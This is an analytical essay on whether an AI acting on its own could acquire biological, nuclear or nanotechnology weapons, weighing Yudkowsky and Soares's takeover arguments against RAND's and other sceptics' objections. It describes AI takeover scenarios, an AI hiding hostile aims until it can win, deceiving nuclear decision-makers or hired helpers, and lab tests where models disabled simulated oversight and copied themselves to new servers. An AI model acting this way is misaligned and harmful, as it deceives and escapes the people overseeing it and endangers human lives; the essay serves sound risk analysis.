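# Could an AI Acquire Biological, Nuclear or Nanotechnology Weapons by Hacking and Experiment?

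## What it would take to acquire these weapons

Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and molecular nanotechnology often come up in discussions of how an advanced artificial intelligence might harm humanity on a very large scale. Biological weapons spread disease using living organisms or their toxins. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atoms. Molecular nanotechnology does not exist, but it would consist of machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The question is whether an AI acting on its own, meaning one that pursues an aim no person gave it or would approve, could acquire any of these by hacking or running experiments.

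An AI is software that can calculate, write, send messages and operate machines over a network, but none of that kills a population by itself. Many accounts of AI catastrophe therefore include a step in which the software gains physical power, and a weapon is an obvious way to gain it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one such account as a chain of three links. The hazard is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental work. The event is that it makes biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The story comes from a work of fiction, and the paper acknowledges that some readers may find the exact pathway unrealistic. It adds that people who discuss such scenarios usually focus on the first link, specifically on how to prevent superintelligence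 or give it acceptable goals.

The middle link deserves more attention than that, since any estimate of the risk has to multiply by it. Suppose two people agree on how likely a hostile superintelligence is. If one thinks it would have an even chance of arming itself and the other puts the chance at one in a thousand, their estimates for this route to disaster differ by a factor of five hundred. (Other routes, which need no weapon, would need estimates of their own.)

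Expert surveys do not settle how likely an AI is to acquire these weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they put the likelihood that AI with "dangerous capabilities" would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5 percent, assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards. But weapons development and acquisition is only one of eight capabilities in that category, which also includes persuasion and cyber-offence, and a financial loss above $100 billion counts as catastrophic, as do a million deaths. The average therefore does not show how likely the experts think it is that an AI would acquire weapons.

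### Three meanings of "acquire"

For an AI, acquiring a weapon could mean having the information about it, being able to make it, or controlling one that already exists.

Information is the easiest of these for software to acquire, because it can be sent over a network and copied without removing the original. A system trained on the scientific literature also holds a great deal of it without stealing anything. Making a weapon requires physical work by people or machines. Taking control of an existing weapon avoids that work, but the AI would have to get past the owners' safeguards. For nuclear weapons, it would face nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn of attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use. An AI could not take control of existing molecular nanotechnology weapons because there are none.

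Evidence that an AI has knowledge or access is often mistaken for evidence that it could acquire a weapon. A model that beats virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting has shown that it holds information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that a high score on such a test does not establish the ability to carry out an experiment from beginning to end. Similarly, an intruder who reads a laboratory's files has not made anything, and breaking into a defence ministry's office network does not give control of a missile.

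### An AI acting on its own, and a person using one

Most public discussion of AI and weapons is about a terrorist, group or state using an AI as a tool. Official assessments separate this from the case of an AI with aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts biological and chemical weapons under "malicious use" and AI systems that escape human control under "malfunctions". Saeri and colleagues similarly have one category for people using AI as a weapon and another for capabilities that could do harm through misuse, accident or misalignment (an AI having goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend). They acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

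Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns people. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. In several trials, novices have attempted laboratory or planning tasks with and without a model's help. These trials test whether advice can make an untrained person competent, so they apply only partly to an AI acting alone. Such an AI may need no teaching, but it cannot do the physical work itself, so the results matter only if its plan depends on untrained helpers following its instructions. Poor results from novices would not rule out success for an AI that had recruited a trained biologist, and even if novices did well, the AI would still have to find a helper.

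Chan and colleagues argue that uplift depends on the actor. Lone individuals gain mostly information and troubleshooting, and they are still limited by their own skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get past the checks that stop strangers. States gain relatively little because they can already do so much, though a small gain to a large programme may still matter. An AI acting on its own fits none of these descriptions well. It might have a state's breadth of technical knowledge but, at first, less ability to do physical work than one amateur with a rented room.

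Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a serious loss of control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight, and one model, given code that researchers presented as its own, copied it to new servers. The same models tended to make basic mistakes, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) lost track of longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

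That conclusion rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the part about longer jobs is quickly becoming outdated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which the United Nations released in July, includes measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task an AI can finish unaided. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The length AI could manage doubled every 6.6 months before late 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. The tasks are in software and research, so the trend is useful for judging AI's ability to plan and hack, but of little use for judging its ability to do hands-on laboratory work.

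### What any weapons programme needs

Whoever runs it, a weapons programme draws on information, materials, facilities, skilled work, time, and not being noticed.

Information covers anything someone has written down, including published science, secret designs and records of what failed. Holders of the most sensitive files and systems often protect them with an air gap, which physically separates a computer system from outside networks.

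Materials include what the weapon is made of and what its makers use up in producing it. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at its core. In biology, policymakers pay most attention to synthetic DNA because, as Chan and colleagues put it, synthesis is the step at which a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Makers of synthetic DNA therefore check what a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice called synthesis screening.

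Facilities range from a single room to an industrial complex. A wet lab is a laboratory for physical biological or chemical work, as opposed to work on a computer. Two newer kinds of laboratory matter a great deal for an AI because it has no body. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that paying customers operate remotely through software. In an autonomous laboratory, an AI chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls this a "self-driving laboratory" and includes in its definition that the laboratory works within a defined experimental domain. A robotic laboratory built to test one sort of compound therefore can't do laboratory work in general.

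Skilled work draws on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or from a mentor. King, who builds machines to automate science and expects them to transform it, still ranks human scientists ahead of them in physical grounding and tacit understanding of experiments. But Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems can already supply some of what people used to learn only in the lab, so this barrier may be getting lower.

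An AI that plans a thousand times faster than a person would shorten the planning, but cultures would still take time to grow and industrial plants would still take time to process material. A failed attempt means starting again, so how much the AI could shorten this physical work depends on how many attempts it needs.

A weapons programme also has to avoid being noticed, and the other requirements make this harder because purchases, buildings, recruits and delays all leave traces that a supplier, a colleague or an intelligence service may pick up. Outside interference may then stop a programme that would otherwise have succeeded.

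An actor can sometimes trade one ingredient for another. Money buys skilled work, patience makes up for clumsiness, and seizing a finished weapon does away with the need for materials and a factory. So a shortage under one heading does not always stop a programme. The three technologies also run short in different places:

| Ingredient | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Molecular nanotechnology |
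|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Much in open research | Principles public, designs secret | Theory only |
| Materials | Overlap with ordinary research supplies | Scarce and heavily guarded | Unknown |
| Facilities | Wet lab | Large industrial plants | None exist |
| Skilled work | Hands-on, partly tacit | Many specialist trades | No one has the skills yet |
| Time | Repeated rounds of lab work | Usually years | Unknown, basic research first |
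| Not being noticed | Hard to tell from legitimate work | Hard to hide | Untested |

The hardest parts of acquiring a nuclear weapon are getting the material and hiding any effort to produce it, and better advice helps little with either. A biological programme is harder to tell apart from medical research and depends more on skill, which advice might improve. It is unclear whether any human or machine could build a nanotechnology weapon at all. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, a report on an April 2026 meeting of more than 100 experts in California, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to affect nuclear and biological threats differently. They write that AI companies may be the first to see a new capability, but that it takes people who know weapons to judge when it creates a concrete danger.

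### Where official assessment stands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, likewise found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

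The effect of this on the actual danger is much less certain. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, while a later one found substantial help on stand-in tasks. The samples were small, and new models soon made the results outdated. Better studies are hard to run because governments classify much of the relevant data. A realistic trial of weapons-making could also break national law or the treaties banning such weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

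Some experts hold that novices still face serious challenges in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures, but Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much these barriers constrain anyone. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the warning alongside the AI Security Institute's findings that AI gave better answers to biology questions but still had trouble with a complete design task.

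All of this is about AI helping people. The *International AI Safety Report* has a section on biological and chemical weapons and another on loss of control, but none that covers the two together and none on nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. Its list of capabilities relevant to loss of control, which is not meant to be complete, includes deception, persuasion and self-replication but no laboratory or weapons skills. Anyone asking whether an AI could acquire these weapons on its own has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes.

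### Three views and where they part

People who disagree about AI catastrophe mostly agree about what AI can do today. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze guests' arguments on a long-running technology podcast, and found that the two sides on existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the pattern fits the dispute over weapons, which has three main views.

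One view is that a capable enough AI would acquire these weapons by means that people may be unable to foresee, as in the scenarios of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Another is that the physical work would hold back any AI, however clever. A study of extinction scenarios by the American research organisation RAND gives this view some support. A third view is that the AI would get people to do most of the physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

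Papers on this question disagree about whether hacking would give an AI only files and money, or also control of laboratories and weapons. They also disagree about how much experiment is needed and how much of it calculation could replace, and about whether robots, willing helpers or unwitting contractors would do the physical work. Finally, they differ on what skill and materials a weapon requires, and whether these would stay scarce once expert advice is plentiful.

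## The case that a capable enough AI would succeed

The people most confident that an AI could arm itself start with what intelligence did for humans and discuss particular weapons later. Yudkowsky made this comparison in an essay in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Early humans had unimpressive claws and teeth and no armour, so an observer comparing them with lions would have had no reason to expect tanks. Yudkowsky wrote that people who call intelligence no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans used their intelligence to invent both guns and money.

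Yudkowsky also thought the word "intelligence" misleads people by making them picture someone brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with other people. He used the word to mean everything that separates humans from chimpanzees, including persuasion, politics and long-term planning. On that scale the gap between a fool and Einstein is tiny, and an AI could be far beyond both. He suggested that such an AI might need only a short time, by human standards, to reach molecular nanotechnology or some other way of building things quickly.

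The comparison leaves out the tens of thousands of years it took humans to get from spears to tanks, during which many people tried things, failed and passed on what they learned. No individual, however clever, could have made that leap alone. An AI would have the enormous advantage of starting with the written record of that effort, but the record doesn't cover what nobody has tried.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a sequence of events in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises the sequence in four stages. Researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself. The AI takes over most of that work and becomes vastly more capable. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts in the open. Along the way it may gain what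 Bostrom calls superpowers, which are abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. They include hacking, technology research and making money.

### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares have each put the case differently, but its main line has five steps:

1. The laws of physics permit technologies far more powerful than any that people have built.
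2. A much better thinker would need fewer experiments to develop them.
3. It could reach laboratories, money and helpers through the internet.
4. People cannot list in advance all the routes that a better strategist would find.
5. So showing that one proposed route would fail does not show that the AI would fail.

The evidence about what physics allows comes mostly from living things. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes algae as microscopic factories that run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution keeps one small useful change at a time, so it rarely reaches designs that need several changes at once to be useful. Engineers can make all the changes together, and their aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. Yudkowsky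 and Soares therefore treat biology as a minimum for what technology could do. They accept that a machine can be possible in principle and still be beyond an early smarter-than-human AI. Chemists also dispute whether the machines Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind could work at all.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humans would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because the shopping would still take an hour.

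But they think that a good enough thinker could also shorten the hour of testing in the shop. It might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test. It might run many rough tests at once and do the extra work of separating their results. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. Human engineers already shift effort between thinking and testing. Software developers test constantly because mistakes are usually easy to fix, while space probe designers work very hard to get the design right before launch.

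Their main historical example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They say it went eight years without a test on new data, until the eclipse measurements of 1919, and that science lost nothing by the delay because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The actual history supports them less well, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. Eight years before it, in 1911, his earlier reasoning predicted only half of the bending of starlight that astronomers later measured. A better thinker might have avoided that mistake. Even so, astronomers had already collected the decisive measurements for Einstein's problem, and an AI designing a weapon could not count on the data it needed already existing.

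Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under a $3 billion budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. This does show people finding and easing a bottleneck, but the savings were modest and came partly from better equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the need for experiments is "likely to be a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem" as a constraint. Their examples support roughly that claim, but don't show whether an AI would need a few rounds of experiments or hundreds to develop a weapon.

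Yudkowsky made the claim about reaching the physical world most clearly in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argued that a sufficiently powerful AI with any reasonable connection to the outside world would easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". The AI would not need a body to get started, because laboratories take orders by email and people accept jobs from strangers online.

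In a related argument, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, observes that large projects have always needed many workers, which has held back those that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. If AI does the work, a project to cause mass death could go ahead with very few people. This applies whether a human fanatic uses the AI or the AI acts on its own. AI Impacts notes that the argument identifies this effect but not its size.

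### The published scenarios

*AGI Ruin* describes a scenario in which an AI orders biological molecules from commercial firms and pays or persuades an unwitting person to combine them. The result is a tiny factory that builds still smaller machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky had been telling versions of this story for years. Critics used to reply that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold. He says this objection became rarer after the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem.

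Yudkowsky called the nanotechnology story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and that its real plan would probably be better. But if nobody can build the tiny factory, or if building it would take decades of experiment, the story sets no minimum, and the case has to depend on routes that nobody has described.

One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells a story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes its developer's control, gathers money, computers and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. People turn to AI for help against the disease, and this gives Sable more computing power and more robots. It eventually becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs people.

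*Resources for Part II* says that this story "isn't a prediction". It acknowledges that each choice made in writing the story might look plausible alone, but that the whole path becomes very unlikely after only a few such choices. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance of going as described, the chance that all ten do is only 11 percent. The paper claims that many other paths end in the same place, so the outcome is easier to predict than the route.

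The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", also published in 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, governments and companies give an AI increasing authority and let it build a large economy run by robots. The AI then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. The AI Futures Project offered the scenario as its best guess at the time, but considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later part, which includes the biological weapons.

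"AI 2027" is weak evidence that an AI could arm itself by hacking or secret experiment, because its AI needs neither. By the time it makes the weapons, it already runs factories and laboratories with human permission. Sceptics of a sudden secret strike consider it more realistic that an AI would gain this kind of control before it made weapons.

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

Nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's standard example in 2022, but by 2025 it was no longer part of his main argument. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, he and Soares write that their guess about it "isn't critical" to their book. They say they deliberately wrote a takeover scenario in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. They put most of the technical discussion online instead of in the book.

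However, they have not abandoned the idea. In the same text, they write that the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence would develop some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". Tiny molecular machines also appear in the last chapter of the book's story, after the AI has won. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the exact technologies in that chapter as speculative "in a sense". They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than they are about which machines it would use.

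The change makes the case easier to check. Nobody has made a self-copying machine of the kind in the 2022 story, so there is little experience to compare it with. The 2025 story depends on biology, hired or deceived helpers, and computers the AI has taken or rented. People have experience with all of these, and much of the evidence is public. A reader who rejects nanotechnology still has to answer the newer version. Yudkowsky and Soares now have to defend it against what is known about laboratories and the people who work in them.

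### Routes that nobody can list

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use a plan that humans have not thought of, so finding a fatal flaw in every published scenario would not change their view much. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they do not know. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2025) attributes a similar argument to people who speculate about superintelligence. They say a chimpanzee might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

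The best-known version of this argument is about chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a match against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They could easily predict that it would win, but not which moves it would make, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. They expect that a smarter AI would likewise be harder to predict in the real world but more certain to achieve its goals.

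The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who says that a danger must be imaginary if nobody can describe it in detail. It is weaker as an argument that the AI would win. People are confident about Stockfish because chess programs have repeatedly beaten strong players, and there is no such record for AI systems trying to acquire weapons. A chess program also knows the rules completely, can easily practise millions of games, and starts with the same pieces as its opponent. Even a perfect player loses from a bad enough position against someone who knows how to finish the game, and an AI with no hands, materials or legal standing might start from such a position.

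Yudkowsky acknowledges in *AGI Ruin* that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at something as simple as noughts and crosses, where a careful player can always force a draw. He expects humans to lose in complicated settings that they understand poorly, such as the human mind. Acquiring a weapon involves both sorts of setting. Persuading a laboratory worker is complicated and poorly understood, but obtaining enriched uranium leaves much less room for ingenuity, because its guards know what a thief would want.

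It is also uncertain how alien a superintelligence's strategies would be. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay comparing narrow AI systems with general ones, discusses AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its author would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. Yet most of AlphaZero's play matched ideas that humans already had. If a superintelligence pursued weapons in the same way, it would take mostly familiar routes with far greater skill, and a list of the obstacles on those routes would still be useful.

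Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to a weapon, each with a one-in-ten chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If a critic proves that one of the ten is impossible, the figure falls only to 61 percent, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that refuting a single scenario changes little. But suppose every route depends on the same stage of physical work, which the AI has a one-in-ten chance of completing unnoticed. Its overall chance is then at most ten percent, even with a thousand routes. A critic can therefore weaken the case more by finding an unlikely step that all the routes share than by attacking them one at a time.

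### Whether anyone could test it

The claim that an AI "would find some way" does not specify the method, the date or how capable the AI must be, so if an AI tries and fails, a believer can say it was not capable enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the dispute. They accept that it is unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligent systems but none about the systems that come before them.

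Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute claims about what AI systems would want, but one of their points applies directly to weapons. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at a middle level of capability where, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. People could observe and correct problems during that period. If Barnett and colleagues are right, clumsy or partial attempts to acquire weapons should come before any successful one.

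Yudkowsky expects no such warning, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that an AI with hostile aims would hide them until it was nearly certain to win. This is reasonable to expect of a good strategist, but it makes the theory even harder to test, because years without an attempt would not be evidence for or against it.

A better test of the part about ability is how well an AI does harmless tasks. If a system could design a weapon with hardly any laboratory work, it could presumably design medicines and materials the same way, and its developer would be keen to sell them. So anyone can check the claim that better thinkers need fewer experiments by looking at ordinary science. (An AI might conceal its ability, but it would have to do so in every commercial use as well.) Similarly, anyone who gives AI agents legitimate work can see how well they hire people, place orders and manage projects.

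Even so, it may not be possible to test the overall claim. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. They identify conditions that a formal model would have to meet before it could help to evaluate the arguments. Based on these conditions, they suggest that the dynamics might be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not the risk is real. The overall claim could therefore be true even if it can't be tested, and the opposite claim, that no AI could ever succeed, is just as hard to test in advance.

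The argument from unknown routes cannot be tested, which counts against holding its conclusion with great confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that they did not intend their book's title to express complete certainty, but they still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. That judgement covers the AI's motives as well as its means, but it still requires near certainty about the means, which an argument from unknown routes cannot provide.

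### Whether it assumes its conclusion

If "capable enough" means "capable enough to acquire a weapon", the claim that such an AI would succeed is true by definition and therefore uninformative. *AGI Ruin* comes close to this when it refers to "sufficiently high cognitive powers" without specifying what would be sufficient. The superpowers Bostrom describes raise the same problem. An AI that is better at technology research, hacking and strategy than the rest of civilisation combined would very probably get its weapon, but most of the dispute is about whether any AI would reach that position.

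The argument is not circular if it starts from the usual definition of a superintelligence, which is about mental work and does not mention laboratories or weapons. But it needs a further premise, that acquiring a weapon is mostly mental work. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that inventing the machines they describe "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that they do not expect the testing to take all that long, though they present this as their best guess. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, disputes this point and argues that until an AI has built machines of its own, it will have to do its research through slow and imperfect human hands.

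## The case that physical work would hold it back

People who doubt that intelligence alone would let an AI acquire these weapons tend to make two arguments. The first is that nobody can be sure how an untried device will behave until someone builds it, and building takes time, money and labor. The second is that the longer a large physical project runs, the more time other people have to find it and stop it.

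*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes both arguments. Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, has always assumed that a machine could outdo the best humans at just about everything. But Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh also rejects comparisons with chess, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, because in the physical world someone has to haul the material, and an attacker has to prepare in many countries without getting caught.

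Kaveh's main example is the robot-run economy in "AI 2027". Moving enough material for a machine civilisation would certainly be slow, but a weapon needs far less. This objection is therefore stronger against the factories in that story than against its biological weapons. The risk of getting caught during the preparations applies to both, at least if the AI has to prepare in secret.

### Trial and error

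*Contra EY*, the 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, gives the most detailed version of the argument about knowledge. It breaks his nanotechnology story into engineering steps and finds that the story assumes, without saying so, that the AI could carry them all out without the many failed attempts that human inventors need.

The post contrasts fast projects that built on decades of earlier work with slower inventions that had little earlier work to build on. In the first group, Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. In the second, the post counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to the first mass-produced aeroplane, 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb. It concludes that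 an AI, however clever, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

Some of these figures are poor evidence. Factories built tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War, well within 27 years of the Wrights' first efforts. The bomb depended on the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938, less than seven years before its first use. The post also counts the time digital photography took to become cheaper than film, which measures commercial success rather than how long the invention took. Someone making a weapon needs it to work but doesn't need to sell it, and by the post's count the Wrights had a working prototype after four years. A commenter adds that many inventions were delayed for decades because better materials weren't available or nobody was interested.

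These corrections reduce the estimate from decades to years, but not to days. The main distinction is still that nobody has built self-copying molecular machines, whereas governments have already made nuclear and biological weapons, so the 30-year figure is little evidence of how long those weapons would take. *Contra EY* discusses them briefly when it considers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. It argues that either people could already carry out an attack with such weapons, in which case the AI makes the danger only somewhat worse, or the attack needs the same long trial and error. The commenter thinks "somewhat" is far too weak, because an organisation that seriously wanted to kill everyone would be alarming even if it used only existing methods.

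The post claims that an AI would depend on "imperfect human hands", and quotes a commenter who argues that hacking a factory would not be enough. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products, and someone has to physically adjust the machines before it can make anything else. People also load the raw materials, move half-finished goods between production lines and test the results. Even in a plant with the right equipment, computer chips take roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw material. An AI that bought the factory legally would face the same delays.

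An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would need much more than one factory. *Contra EY* borrows the example of a pencil, which needs timber, graphite, rubber, metal and lacquer from several countries and the work of millions of people. Computers have a much more complicated supply chain, so an AI that killed its suppliers before replacing them would soon run out of spare parts.

The post also cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effort needed to keep chip density growing at its usual rate had risen 18-fold since 1971. According to the post, this means that even an AI would find each advance harder than the last. But the extra effort did keep progress going, and an AI could provide a large supply of cheap research effort. The finding is more relevant to how much effort research takes than to how much of it has to happen in a laboratory.

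Robots may weaken the claim that an AI would need human hands. A RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI raises the possibility that millions of robots in general use could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An AI could then do physical work through those robots, though a software update would not make a robot built to move boxes capable of laboratory work.

Another commenter on *Contra EY* agrees that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but expects it to work much faster than human researchers if people cooperate, and thinks that secrecy might be a big constraint. An AI working openly could use many laboratories at once and ask for whatever it needed, but people would be watching. To hide its work, it would have to place smaller orders, use fewer helpers and give each of them a false explanation, which would slow it down.

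### RAND's three scenarios

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND applied similar reasoning to particular catastrophes. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. Their reasoning, Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. The team did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

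They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild. This judgement is based on what the weapons could do, so it would be the same whoever launched them.

The study also has a finding about access, which matters more here. It considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear strike: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI could take control without permission. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports the conclusion that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of strict safeguards in command and control. Vermeer and colleagues added that this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain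 or an AI gained unauthorised access.

The RAND researchers were less reassuring about engineered pandemics. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. The greatest difficulty they identified for an AI would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off, after most of the people who kept its power stations and data centres running had died. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

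Much of this difficulty would arise only after the AI had acquired and used a weapon. For the earlier stages, according to the study, an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots. ABC News notes that in the study's scenario, humans rather than an autonomous AI oversee and carry out the attack. The study therefore identifies physical work as an obstacle but does not test how well an AI could get round it.

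The third scenario was deliberate overheating of the planet with greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer and colleagues judged that this could make the Earth uninhabitable, and called it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they could not see clearly how AI would play a key role. An AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a very large scale and conceal the work and its purpose from international monitors.

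Across the three scenarios, they identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Governments and companies can therefore also use the list as a set of indicators, tracking how much machinery AI systems control, how well they deceive people and how long they could run without maintenance.

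The list of requirements is more useful than the verdicts on the three scenarios, because a requirement common to every route also limits routes that nobody has thought of. Any weapon seems to require control over something physical. The AI needs concealment only while people can still stop it.

An AI could acquire a weapon while it still depended on people to maintain it, although it would then have a strong reason not to use the weapon on everyone. One of the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues made a similar argument. The guest expected superintelligence to arrive before AI could sustain itself without human infrastructure, so an AI that brought down civilisation would die out while some humans survived. That risk would not deter an AI that did not care about its own survival, or one that only wanted to threaten people.

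### The "no hurry" reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, answered RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that RAND set the wrong test. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. Once an AI controlled humanity in this way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period. A comment below the article defending its position adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years.

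The article cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. Since that is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, the Observatory concludes that taking control is far easier than killing everybody.

The objection is right that extinction is too demanding a test. An AI that could kill a hundred million people would have acquired a terrible weapon, even if RAND would be right that humanity would survive it. The objection also answers the problem of needing people for maintenance, since an AI in secure control could make people build robots and power stations for decades and do without those people only when it was ready.

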